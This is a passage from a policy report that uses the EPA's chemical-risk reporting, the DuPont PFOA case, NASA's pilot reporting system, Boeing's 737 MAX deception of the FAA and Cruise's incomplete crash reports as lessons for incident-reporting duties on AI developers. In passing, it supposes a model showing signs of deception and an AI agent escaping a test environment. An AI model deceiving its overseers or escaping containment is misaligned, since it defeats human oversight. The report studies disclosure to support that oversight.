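The EPA complained that companies were "wrongly discounting" results from animal studies. A company toxicologist might see extra tumours in rats, compare them with the rest of the evidence and conclude that the chemical was safe for people. But the law requires a report when evidence reasonably supports a conclusion of substantial risk, even if the company's own experts reject that conclusion and turn out to be right. A low threshold leaves less of the decision to people whose employer would prefer a particular answer. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that finds signs of deception in a model and decides they are probably harmless.

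The companies had a better case on contamination. The EPA's 1978 guidance told them to report the "widespread and previously unsuspected distribution" of a chemical in the environment, but they disagreed about what "widespread" meant. In June 1991, after companies considering the audit programme raised questions, the EPA suspended that part of the guidance. It proposed a replacement in 1993 and received comments from 49 companies and industry associations. They asked for "bright lines" and a decision tree, and argued that companies should have to report contamination only if it did present a substantial risk, not if it might.

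The EPA concluded that its final guidance would differ so much from the old version that it should apply only to future reports. It therefore cancelled the second phase of the audit programme, which would have covered contamination. The agency published the new guidance, *TSCA Section 8(e); Notification of Substantial Risk; Policy Clarification and Reporting Guidance* (2003), 12 years after suspending the old one.

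Section 8(e) remained in force throughout, and a company with doubts could always ask the EPA, but asking would often have meant revealing what the company had found. The problem also returned as testing methods changed. After the manufacturer 3M complained about several areas of confusion, the EPA admitted in its 2026 statement that its guidance was out of date and promised a new draft. The subjects it plans to clarify include contamination and results from newer kinds of safety test. Frontier AI changes much faster than toxicology, so guidance for developers would need to be revised much more often.

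### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont used perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA) to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. PFOA doesn't break down in the environment. The Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data* reported that by 2005, companies had used PFOA for 50 years and researchers had found it in the blood of 95% of the Americans they tested.

Inside Justice's *Record EPA Penalty Calls for Action, Not Celebration* traces DuPont's alleged reporting failure to 1981. According to the EPA, DuPont found PFOA that year in the blood of pregnant workers at the plant, and at least one of them had passed it to her fetus. The EPA also alleged that DuPont detected the chemical in local public water supplies in the mid-1980s and knew by 1991 that the level exceeded its own community guideline.

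The EPA learned of this through a lawsuit, not by inspecting the plant. The lawyer Robert Bilott represented a West Virginia farmer whose cattle were dying near a DuPont landfill. He obtained internal company documents through the suit and sent them to the EPA in 2001, about 20 years after the blood tests.

The EPA filed two complaints against DuPont in 2004, alleging four violations, and later added four counts based on information it obtained after starting the case. In December 2005 Granta Nakayama, the EPA's head of enforcement, asked the agency's appeals board to approve a settlement. The case covered data that the EPA had requested under a waste law, as well as information that DuPont had allegedly been required to volunteer under section 8(e) (Nakayama, 2005, *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order*). A company may be able to argue that it didn't realise it had to report something,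 but that argument is much weaker when the government has asked for the information.

DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million. Of this, $10.25 million was a civil penalty, which the EPA (2005) described as the largest it had ever obtained in an administrative case. The other $6.25 million went to environmental projects. BuildingGreen's *DuPont Fined by EPA* reported that $5 million of it paid for research into whether nine of DuPont's products could break down into PFOA, and $1.25 million for a chemistry project in schools near the plant.

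DuPont admitted no liability. Its general counsel, Stacey Mobley, said the company could have fought the case for several years but wanted to move on, according to CBS News' *DuPont Stuck With Big Teflon Fine*. As a result, no court decided whether the findings met the section 8(e) threshold. A company could argue that a chemical's presence in someone's blood isn't evidence of injury. That argument is harder to make about studies of possible birth defects, because the EPA's guidance lists birth defects among the effects serious enough to report without separate evidence of exposure.

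The record penalty was small for DuPont. In a 2016 article in The New York Times Magazine, Nathaniel Rich put the company's profit from products made with PFOA at about $1 billion a year, so the penalty was about 1% of one year of that profit. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay about $671 million, or about 65 times the penalty, to settle some 3,550 lawsuits from people who blamed PFOA for cancers and other illnesses.

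If $671 million roughly measures what a company pays once a hazard becomes known, a company facing a $10.25 million penalty for not reporting would save money by staying silent unless its chance of discovery was above 98%. This exaggerates the case for silence. In the model, the cost of the hazard becoming known is fixed, but for a continuing hazard it can grow every year that the company says nothing. If DuPont had reported in 1981 and stopped the pollution, fewer people would have drunk contaminated water and the company would have owed less. The lawsuits came decades after the decision to stay silent, and the people who made that decision may not have expected to still be at the company when it had to pay.

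The 1991 audit programme was also open to DuPont, which could have disclosed a late study of human effects for a $15,000 penalty, with its total penalties capped at $1 million. If the EPA's allegations were correct, DuPont still withheld its most important findings. The programme reduced only the EPA's own penalty, and disclosure could still have led to lawsuits from neighbours and lost sales of Teflon. With that much money at stake, DuPont had more to fear from a lawyer with access to its files than from the EPA's penalty.

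### What the EPA did with the reports

Section 8(e) doesn't require the EPA to respond to the reports companies must submit. The agency quickly screens each notice to decide who should see it and whether it needs a closer look. This screening is not a full risk assessment, and the EPA says a notice doesn't necessarily lead to immediate regulation.

The GAO found little regulation under the Act. In almost 18 years the EPA had issued rules to control nine chemicals. It had reviewed the risks of about 1,200 of the 62,000 chemicals already on the market when it began reviewing new ones in 1979, and was reviewing about 100 more each year. At that rate, reviewing the roughly 16,000 it considered most important would have taken 160 years. An earlier GAO audit, *Toxic Substances*, published in 1991, tracked the results of safety tests. Since 1976 the EPA had received results for only 22 chemicals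 and had assessed 13 of them. It concluded that three were dangerous but regulated none, because it didn't believe they posed a significant or unreasonable risk.

More information wouldn't have solved all of this. To restrict a chemical, the EPA needed substantial evidence that the benefits outweighed the costs. It spent several years preparing a rule to phase out nearly all products containing asbestos, whose dangers were well documented. In 1991, a federal appeals court decided that the evidence was insufficient. The audit programme's thousands of studies began to arrive around the time of this ruling, which showed how hard it would be for the EPA to act on them.

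The agency has also had trouble keeping up with the notices. In October 2025 the EPA (2025) announced that it had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000, which had been growing for four years. That is more than five years' worth at the recent rate of 552 a year. Staff marked 920 of the notices as high interest and sent them to other parts of the agency, so an urgent warning could have sat in the backlog for years.

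Publishing risk notices offers some protection if the agency doesn't read them. In 2022 the EPA published thousands of additional notices and new-chemical submissions and promised to release future ones almost immediately (EPA, 2022). Non-confidential notices now go online automatically, so a scientist or a worried neighbour may see one before the EPA has dealt with it. Companies can still claim that parts of a notice are confidential.

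The EPA says many companies have told it that they acted on the hazards they reported by warning workers and customers, changing labels or manufacturing methods, running further tests, or stopping making or using a chemical, at least for a time. The EPA gives no numbers, and its 2026 statement repeats the list in the 2009 edition almost word for word. The claim is still plausible, because managers who have told the government in writing that a chemical may be dangerous would find it hard to explain to a jury why they changed nothing.

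## Aviation: protection for those who report, prosecution for misleading the regulator

When a chemical company reports a hazard to the EPA, it identifies itself to the agency that can fine it. American pilots can report their own mistakes without taking that risk, because they send the reports to NASA, which removes their names. Companies that mislead the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can face criminal charges, as Boeing did after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people.

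### How pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew making the same approach had narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which started in April 1976. The FAA pays for it and NASA runs it. According to NASA, the system was meant to be voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent.

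Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), anyone can send NASA a report, including pilots, cabin crew, mechanics and air traffic controllers. The form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA can use to ask questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. It deletes anything else that could identify the people involved. If the report describes an urgent hazard, NASA sends a version without names to the FAA and others who can act on it. The FAA has promised not to ask for the reports, and its regulations forbid it to use them to punish anyone.

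The pilot should keep the receipt because the FAA may hear of the same event from somebody else. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine them or suspend their licence if they can prove they filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the day they learned or should have learned of it.

This waiver covers only inadvertent violations. It excludes crimes, accidents and events that reveal a lack of competence, as well as anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. NASA forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA with the names attached. Reports of accidents go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. People who report to NASA must still make any other reports that the law requires.

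A pilot therefore faces a very different choice from the AI developer in the earlier model, whose report always revealed the incident. A pilot who reports to NASA is no more likely to be caught than one who stays silent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the FAA will hear about a pilot's mistake anyway, and that a suspension would cost the pilot $30,000 in pay. Silence then costs $6,000 on average, while reporting takes only the time needed to fill in a form, so the pilot is better off reporting even though nobody punishes silence.

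NASA expected to receive more than 100,000 reports in 2023, 52% more than in 2020, and to issue about 243 alert notices, according to General Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023). That is about one alert for every 400 reports. NASA accepts almost any report, but experts pick out the important ones. An older article by InvestigateWest described a team of about 10 part-time specialists, with experience as pilots and controllers, who reviewed every report within three days. The director at the time, Linda Connell, said the system could do more with more money, and that its funding had been flat since 1997.

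The number of reports is a poor measure of danger, because people choose whether to send them. A pilot who suspects that the FAA noticed a mistake has more reason to report it than one who is sure that nobody did. NASA called the 2023 increase in reports a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, the Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a separate voluntary programme, interpreted a drop in reports as an encouraging sign that safety measures were working, but promised to check whether people were simply tired of reporting. Both a rise and a fall can be interpreted as good news, so the totals can't show whether flying has become safer. The reports are more useful for finding particular hazards.

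For example, in November 2018, after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash and four months before the second, an airline captain used the reporting system to complain that the plane's flight manual was inadequate. The captain also said that pilots were flying the plane without enough training or information about its systems.

The reporting system mainly protects individuals. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) describes a separate scheme for manufacturers that choose to disclose apparent violations. There is also a proposal for a safe harbour for AI developers under EU law.

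### What Boeing's pilots told the FAA

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a rival's more fuel-efficient airliner. The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and its nose tended to rise in one extreme test manoeuvre, a tight turn at high speed. This might have stopped the FAA from approving the plane. Boeing therefore added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically adjusted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. These facts come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, in which Boeing accepted them as true.

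One group at the FAA decided whether the plane was airworthy, and a separate one, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training pilots of the previous model would need. Boeing wanted the Aircraft Evaluation Group to require nothing stricter than "Level B" training, which a pilot could complete on a computer or tablet in a few hours. "Level D" generally meant training in a full-flight simulator. That requirement would have made the plane harder to sell, because airlines would have had to pay for the simulators and take pilots off paying flights.

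In June 2015 Boeing employees told the training group that MCAS could operate only during the high-speed turn, as Boeing had originally designed it to. Boeing later expanded it to work at nearly every speed the plane could fly, including typical take-off and landing speeds. It told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the change but didn't tell the training group, which provisionally settled on Level B in August 2016.

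Boeing's technical pilots were responsible for keeping the training group informed, but they hadn't known about the change either. On 15 November 2016 their chief was flying a simulator when MCAS came on at low speed. He messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that nobody had told them.

They now knew that the training group was relying on outdated information, and they didn't correct it. A week later the chief technical pilot asked the group to delete a reference to MCAS from its draft report, saying the software operated outside normal flying conditions. He repeated the request in January 2017. The final report, published that July, required only Level B training. Neither the report nor the airlines' manuals mentioned MCAS.

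Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, faulty readings from a single sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots couldn't regain control, according to McGraw Hill's *U.S. Appeals Court Refuses to Reopen Boeing 737 Max Criminal Case* (2026).

### Why prosecutors charged fraud

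In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with a single offence, conspiracy to defraud the United States, for dishonestly obstructing the work of the FAA's training group. This was a more serious charge than failing to file a report, because the government had to show deliberate deceit. But like a penalty for non-reporting, it punished a company for keeping a regulator ignorant.

In a 2024 filing, the U.S. Department of Justice called the charge the "most serious readily provable offense". Prosecutors had the technical pilots' messages, and they didn't have to prove that the plane was unsafe or that the deception had caused anyone's death. A case about the design would probably have been much harder, because the FAA had approved the plane and Boeing could have pointed out that the agency's airworthiness staff knew about the expansion of MCAS.

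Even so, the deception was hard to prove against an individual. Prosecutors charged a former chief pilot with fraud, but he was acquitted in 2022, according to One Mile at a Time's *Boeing Avoids 737 MAX Crash Prosecution & “Felon” Label*. Boeing admitted the facts in a negotiated agreement, so no jury heard the case against the company.

Under that agreement, the government would drop the charge after three years if Boeing paid about $2.5 billion and improved its controls against fraud. The deal broke down, and a second one followed in 2025.

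| | 2021 agreement | Added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| Compensation for victims' families | $500 million | $444.5 million |
| Compensation for airlines | $1.77 billion | None |
| Required spending on compliance, quality and safety | No set amount | At least $455 million |
| Total | About $2.51 billion | About $1.14 billion |

The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, only about a tenth of the 2021 total. By its own estimate, Boeing had saved the same amount because the FAA didn't require simulator training. A company facing only that penalty would at worst break even on the deception. Even the final penalty of $487.2 million, twice the saving, would make the deception unprofitable only if the chance of discovery was above 50%.

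Boeing lost far more from the crashes themselves. The $1.77 billion for airlines covered their losses while the 737 MAX was grounded, and included money Boeing had already paid them. A company that expected its silence to lead to two crashes would have had a strong financial reason to speak up. But the technical pilots were trying to protect the Level B decision, and probably didn't expect anyone to die.

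### From breach to dismissal

The Justice Department initially maintained that the people killed were not legally victims of the crime, and it negotiated the 2021 agreement without consulting their families. Boeing argued that the chain of events between the crime and the deaths was too long, because foreign regulators and pilots had also played a part, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Boeing Deferred Prosecution Agreement on the Ropes*. In October 2022, Judge Reed O'Connor disagreed and found that the deaths were a "reasonably foreseeable consequence" of the conspiracy, as quoted in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Paul Cassell on Boeing Jeffrey Epstein and Remedies for Not Conferring*. The finding gave the families a right to be heard but didn't change the charge.

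In May 2024 the government declared that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) explains that Boeing had improved how its staff communicated with regulators but hadn't done enough to make sure that its factory records were true. It had received hundreds of internal reports about employees wrongly stamping work as complete. The FAA's approval of each aircraft depended on those records, so the regulator may again have been relying on false information.

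In April 2024 Boeing told prosecutors about false stamps at its 787 factory in South Carolina, and they later listed these among their grounds for finding Boeing in breach of its agreement. Boeing had already promised to report suspected fraud, and there was plenty of other evidence against it. Another company might still conclude that disclosure is dangerous, unless its agreement specifies how much credit it will get for coming forward.

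Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty, but some of the families objected. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, complained that the financial terms were not based on the harm Boeing had caused. He also said the deal blamed "midlevel test pilots" for a conspiracy that went to the top of the company, according to Law360's *DOJ Tells Judge Boeing Plea Is The Best The Govt Could Do* (2024). Prosecutors had concluded in 2021 that senior management did not facilitate the misconduct. O'Connor rejected the plea agreement in December 2024.

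The government then agreed not to prosecute at all, on the terms in the table. Boeing could choose its own compliance consultant, as Fortune (2025) reported. Families were divided over the deal. In November 2025 O'Connor dismissed the charge, although he agreed with the objectors that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", as FlightGlobal reported. He said he had no authority to overrule the prosecutors merely because he disagreed with them. The Fifth Circuit found in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that the government had not violated the families' rights and that the court had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. It refused to rehear the case in May 2026, as Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reported.

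The families' objection is serious for anyone who wants to rely on penalties for withholding information. A fraud charge is easier to prove partly because it leaves out most of what people are angry about. The charge against Boeing concerned what two employees concealed from one group at the FAA, and the fine depended on the cost of training. Nobody had to decide whether Boeing should have let one faulty sensor trigger MCAS.

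Civil lawsuits addressed the deaths more directly. In a 2026 trial, Boeing admitted full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash (Finn, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026). The jury awarded $29 million to the family of one victim, an Irish-born United Nations employee (CP24, *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family*, 2026). The two criminal settlements together provided an average of about $2.7 million for each person killed. One verdict may not be typical, and this one came more than seven years after the crash. Boeing had enough money to pay, but a frontier developer might not after a much larger disaster.

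### What the FAA knew, and when

According to the Justice Department, the conspiracy began in November 2016, nearly two years before the first crash, so in principle the government could have punished Boeing before anyone got hurt. But the training group didn't know it was being deceived, and the evidence was in Boeing's internal messages. The government charged Boeing more than four years after those messages, and only because the crashes had prompted an investigation. A larger penalty wouldn't have helped the FAA find the messages sooner, but an employee willing to report them might have.

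Some FAA staff knew about the expansion of MCAS, but the people deciding on pilot training did not. At Boeing, engineers had changed the software without telling the pilots who briefed the regulator. An AI developer could easily have the same problem if the staff who write its safety reports don't hear about late changes to a model. A duty to report therefore needs to specify who must receive the information, and companies need a way to get that information to the person responsible for reporting.

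The training group learned how widely MCAS could operate only after the Lion Air crash. Boeing proposed software changes and the group began to evaluate them, but the planes kept flying. The United States grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and more than four months after the first. The FAA had the power to act throughout that time. Boeing's deception doesn't fully explain the delay, although one of its technical pilots was still misleading the group about what he had known.

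### What AI developers lack

Airlines fly the same few types of aircraft on thousands of flights a day, so a confusing instrument will probably trouble many crews, and someone who reads their reports can spot the pattern. AI models also run an enormous number of times, but developers replace them every few months and people use them for very different tasks, so a near miss may be a poor guide to the next model. Near-miss reports would still be worth collecting, especially from AI agents doing similar work, but analysts would have less time to learn from them.

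Removing names from reports would also protect frontier developers less than it protects pilots, because there are hundreds of thousands of American pilots and only a handful of frontier developers. If a report explained how an AI agent had escaped from a test environment, people in the industry could probably guess whose agent it was. Deleting enough detail to prevent this might make the report useless.

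The FAA has to approve a new type of airliner before American airlines can fly it. It also employs people who can judge what a change to the flight controls means, which helps it interpret reports. Prosecutors had a case against Boeing because its pilots had hidden a fact that the FAA's training group needed for a specific decision. No American agency has to approve a frontier model before its release, so a developer that keeps quiet about a new capability may not be obstructing any official decision. That would make a similar charge harder to bring unless lawmakers had first created a duty to disclose the capability.

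Pilots have personal reasons to report safety problems. They are on the plane, and they need a licence to work, so they value a promise from the FAA not to suspend it. AI engineers don't need a licence to do their jobs. An engineer who wants to report a problem is more likely to worry about losing their job or being sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and a waiver of government penalties wouldn't protect them from either.

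## Cruise: penalties for an incomplete report of a driverless-car crash

Companies that run driverless cars already have to report crashes to the US government. In October 2023 one of them, Cruise, reported that its car had hit a pedestrian in San Francisco but left out that the car had then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later paid three fines for what it failed to tell regulators, and none for the crash itself.

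### The duty to report crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, imposed the reporting duty in its *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). NHTSA served the order on 108 companies, including carmakers, software firms and ride-hailing firms, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving at least some of the time, and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person stays alert. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it.

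At the time of the Cruise crash, a company had to report a serious crash within one day of hearing about it. It had to update the report on the tenth day, and again the following month if it had learned anything important.

The order requires companies to report crashes but doesn't set a safety standard for automated driving, so a company whose cars crash often can still comply with it. NHTSA uses the reports to decide which crashes to look into, and it has separate powers to investigate defects and have unsafe vehicles recalled.

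In 2025 NHTSA eased its crash-reporting order, which some people had expected the new administration to repeal, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), companies have five days to report a serious crash and no longer have to file a ten-day update. They don't have to report some minor crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage, such as when another car bumps into a driverless one. The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. The amended order runs for three years from April 2025.

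### What Cruise knew and what it told regulators

Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM), hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate the crash. The firm's report, published by Cruise (2024), is the most detailed account of it. The lawyers interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents, but did not interview the regulators.

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and did not detect that she was underneath. The car therefore tried to pull over, dragging her at about 7 miles an hour.

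Cruise staff reached the scene within about 15 minutes. One contractor photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved, but the pictures didn't reach the company's database until the early hours. The first news stories had left out the Nissan, and Cruise's executives concentrated on correcting them. Shortly after midnight, the communications team, which did not yet know about the dragging, wrote in a draft statement for reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact.

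At 3:45 a.m. an engineer posted in the company's 77-person emergency channel that the car had moved after the collision. He told a colleague that he believed the woman was underneath it as it moved. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where staff discussed this, and by 6:28 a.m. staff had a 45-second video showing the dragging. Senior leaders discussed it at 6:45 a.m. and decided not to correct the company's public statement. Staff kept telling reporters until that afternoon that the car had stopped immediately.

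Cruise then briefed its regulators. In notes from a prep session for the NHTSA meeting, the deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team planned to play the full video and wait for questions. At 10:30 a.m. the engineer tried to show the video from home, but his internet connection kept failing. NHTSA never saw it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

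The same thing probably happened an hour later with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. Quinn Emanuel thinks Cruise played the full video, perhaps with interruptions, while the DMV says the footage ended when the car first stopped. Either way, nobody described the dragging. Cruise had a lot at stake, because it had already arranged to meet the DMV's director that day to discuss putting more cars on San Francisco's streets.

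At about 12:30 p.m. a Cruise employee phoned the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services, and again left out the dragging. The employee told Quinn Emanuel that he had offered to show the video. The analyst who took the call denied this in a sworn statement filed with the CPUC (2023).

Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. and filed its one-day report at 2:37 p.m. The form asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but the report described nothing after the collision. The paralegal who wrote it told investigators that he hadn't known about the dragging. The deputy general counsel, who had to approve the report, had discussed the dragging that morning.

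At 3:30 p.m. Cruise showed the video to San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials, this time without technical problems. They noticed the second movement and asked about it.

The ten-day update also omitted the dragging. The paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news, particularly about the pedestrian, and took one employee's "no" as applying to the whole report. He filed the same account again, stating that there were no updates. Cruise first described the dragging in a report to NHTSA on 3 November, after GM pressed it to do so.

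### Muddle or deception

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. Cruise had given NHTSA the video within hours and shown it to the city. But two employees said that a colleague had expressed relief that the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging, and one of them recalled hearing that "we dodged a bullet".

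Ten months after publishing the report, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. This makes it difficult to attribute the whole affair to a bad internet connection. It doesn't prove what any particular employee was thinking, because a company may accept a charge to avoid a trial.

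A bigger expected penalty might have persuaded Cruise to disclose the dragging if it was hiding it, but if the company was disorganised, a penalty could help only by making its leaders set up a better reporting process before the next crash. Much of the evidence suggests disorganisation. More than 100 people could have known about the dragging by the next morning, yet nobody was responsible for making sure that regulators knew. Cruise's chief legal officer said he attended the DMV meeting without knowing about the dragging.

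The form's instructions were clear, unlike the EPA's guidance on when a chemical poses a substantial risk, but some Cruise employees still thought NHTSA only wanted to know that a crash had occurred. Luu, who published an abridged version of the Quinn Emanuel report, commented that the behaviour it condemned was normal in the technology industry, and that Cruise had probably been more open than most big technology companies would have. If so, AI developers may need to change some ordinary working habits to comply with a similar duty.

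### The sanctions

Four authorities punished Cruise over the next 13 months.

| Date | Authority | Sanction | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California DMV | Suspended Cruise's permission to run cars without a driver | State regulations on driverless cars, section 227.42: the car's behaviour raised safety concerns, and Cruise's omission hindered the DMV's oversight |
| 20 June 2024 | CPUC | $112,500 | Public Utilities Code, section 5378(b): $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld details |
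| 26 September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting | Federal vehicle safety law: incomplete reports under the Standing General Order |
| November 2024 | Justice Department | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement | Providing a false record to influence a federal investigation |

The DMV imposed the heaviest sanction, although Cruise believed it didn't have to send the DMV a written account of the crash. Cruise thought the DMV's collision report form applied only to cars operating under a testing permit, and this car had a permit for commercial service. The DMV didn't need to prove that Cruise had broken a reporting rule, because its regulations allowed it to suspend a permit over any "act or omission" that made a company's testing an unreasonable risk to the public.

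Cruise first offered to settle with the CPUC for $75,000. In January 2024 a CPUC judge told Cruise to explain why it shouldn't pay $112,500, or some other amount under different sections of the law. An Associated Press report by Liedtke (2023) had put the possible fines at $100,000 a day, or $1.5 million in total. Cruise later raised its offer to $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) described as the maximum the CPUC could impose. The commission accepted the revised settlement on 20 June, according to the CPUC's *CPED Monthly Activity Report* (2024). SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident* (2024) reported that the commission rejected calls for an independent investigation.

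NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which sets out the terms of the $1.5 million settlement, dates the ten-day report to 11 October, so the first report stayed incomplete for 31 days and the ten-day report for 23, a total of 54 days. At the 2025 maximum rate, the penalty for 54 days of violations would be almost exactly what Cruise paid. This may be a coincidence, since the order doesn't explain the figure and also covers four other reports that Cruise had to correct.

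The order also made Cruise report much more than other companies have to. Every 90 days it had to report how many miles its cars had driven in each postal district, what had changed in their software, which traffic laws they were known to have broken, and how the company judged whether the cars were safe. NHTSA could extend these duties for a third year.

As in the Boeing case, federal prosecutors charged the company over what it had told a regulator. NHTSA had received the video about an hour before Cruise filed its one-day report, but the form required a written description, so providing the video wasn't enough to prevent the charge. Requiring a written description would also matter for AI developers, who could otherwise give a regulator thousands of pages of computer logs and leave it to find the incident.

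The prosecutors said they agreed to a lenient settlement partly because Cruise published its internal investigation, shared confidential legal documents and parted with the employees it held responsible. Cruise offered this cooperation only after learning that the government was investigating.

### The fines and the loss of the business

The three fines came to about $2.1 million. Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million, according to SFist. Within days of losing its California permits, Cruise stopped running driverless cars everywhere else. It then recalled all 950 of its vehicles to fix their software. In December 2023 it cut 24% of its staff. Eleven employees who had been directly or indirectly involved in briefing regulators left.

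Cruise never reopened its driverless taxi service. In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding the business. GM had spent more than $10 billion on it since 2016, and the fines amounted to about 0.02% of that sum.

The incomplete report didn't cause all of these losses. GM blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. One of the DMV's two reasons for suspending the permits was that the car had driven off with a person underneath it, so the DMV might have suspended them even if Cruise had described the dragging at the first meeting.

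The fines alone were too small to make most companies report. Suppose that admitting the dragging would have cost Cruise $50 million, the earlier model's figure for the cost of a problem becoming known. If Cruise hid the dragging and was found out, it would bear that cost plus a $2.1 million penalty, so honesty would be cheaper only if the chance of discovery was above 96%. The chance may well have been that high in this case, because NHTSA had a copy of the video and city officials had watched it by the end of the first day.

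The threat of losing a permit scares companies far more, but it can also discourage reporting. If a company expects to lose its permit whether or not it tells the truth, it has no reason to volunteer bad news. The threat encourages honesty only if the regulator treats companies that come forward noticeably better than those that don't. The DMV's order at least made clear that the omission counted against Cruise. To get its permits back, Cruise had to explain in detail, among other conditions, why it hadn't initially shared complete information.

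### What regulators did with the information

On the afternoon of 3 October, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether the company should take its cars off the road until they had a quick fix. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided that the evidence didn't justify this, and the chief executive reportedly called the crash an extremely rare event. The cars kept running without drivers for another three weeks.

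It isn't clear how much of this delay the omission caused. NHTSA had the full video from the first afternoon and learned of the dragging from it, but didn't open an investigation until 16 October. The DMV heard about the second movement from another government agency. It received its own copy of the video on 13 October and suspended the permits 11 days later. A complete account on the first day would probably have helped the DMV most.

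Still, the information led to action much faster than it did at the EPA. A month after the crash, Cruise filed its recall, with a software update that would have kept the car stationary after it hit the woman. Both agencies could act on what they learned, NHTSA by opening a defect investigation and the DMV by suspending a permit.

NHTSA's investigation began with four incidents involving pedestrians. Cruise had reported two of them, and the agency knew of the other two only from social media. The Standing General Order covers crashes, so a company doesn't have to report a near miss with a pedestrian.

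### Why the crash totals can't rank companies

NHTSA publishes the crash reports, but they don't include how many miles each company's fleet has driven, so counting them can make a large, safe fleet look worse than a small, dangerous one. NHTSA says companies have sometimes confused automated driving with driver assistance when filing, and it has been working with them to correct the data. The 2025 changes removed some minor crashes from the reports, so a fall in the total since then may not mean safer driving. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep parts of their written accounts confidential.

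Crash reports would be hard to compare even if the mileage were known, because companies differ in how many of their own crashes they hear about. Cruise's cars sent data to the company within seconds of a collision. The maker of a privately owned car with driver assistance may learn of a crash only if the car transmits data or somebody complains. Suppose two companies' cars drive the same distance and each have 100 reportable crashes. If one company hears of 95 and the other of 40, the first will look more than twice as dangerous.

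The duty to report begins when a company receives "notice" of a crash. NHTSA defines this broadly, to include information from the vehicles themselves, customers, news stories and lawsuits, even if the company hasn't checked it. But a company that collects less data will still receive fewer notices and have less to report, as with chemical makers that run fewer toxicity tests. Ranking companies by their number of reports would therefore penalise those that monitor their cars most closely, and the same would be true of AI developers that monitor their agents closely.

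Companies can also file reports late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla, which had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. Most of these reports had been due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA set out to determine what had caused the delays, whether Tesla had failed to file other reports, and whether the ones it had filed were complete.

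At the current maximum rate, a single report filed 100 days late could cost a company about $2.8 million, more than all of Cruise's fines combined. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a company's data system failed by accident or the company was content to leave it broken. If regulators accept such failures as an excuse, companies have less reason to maintain the systems they use to learn about crashes.

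## California's SB 53: penalties for safety documents that are missing, false or not followed

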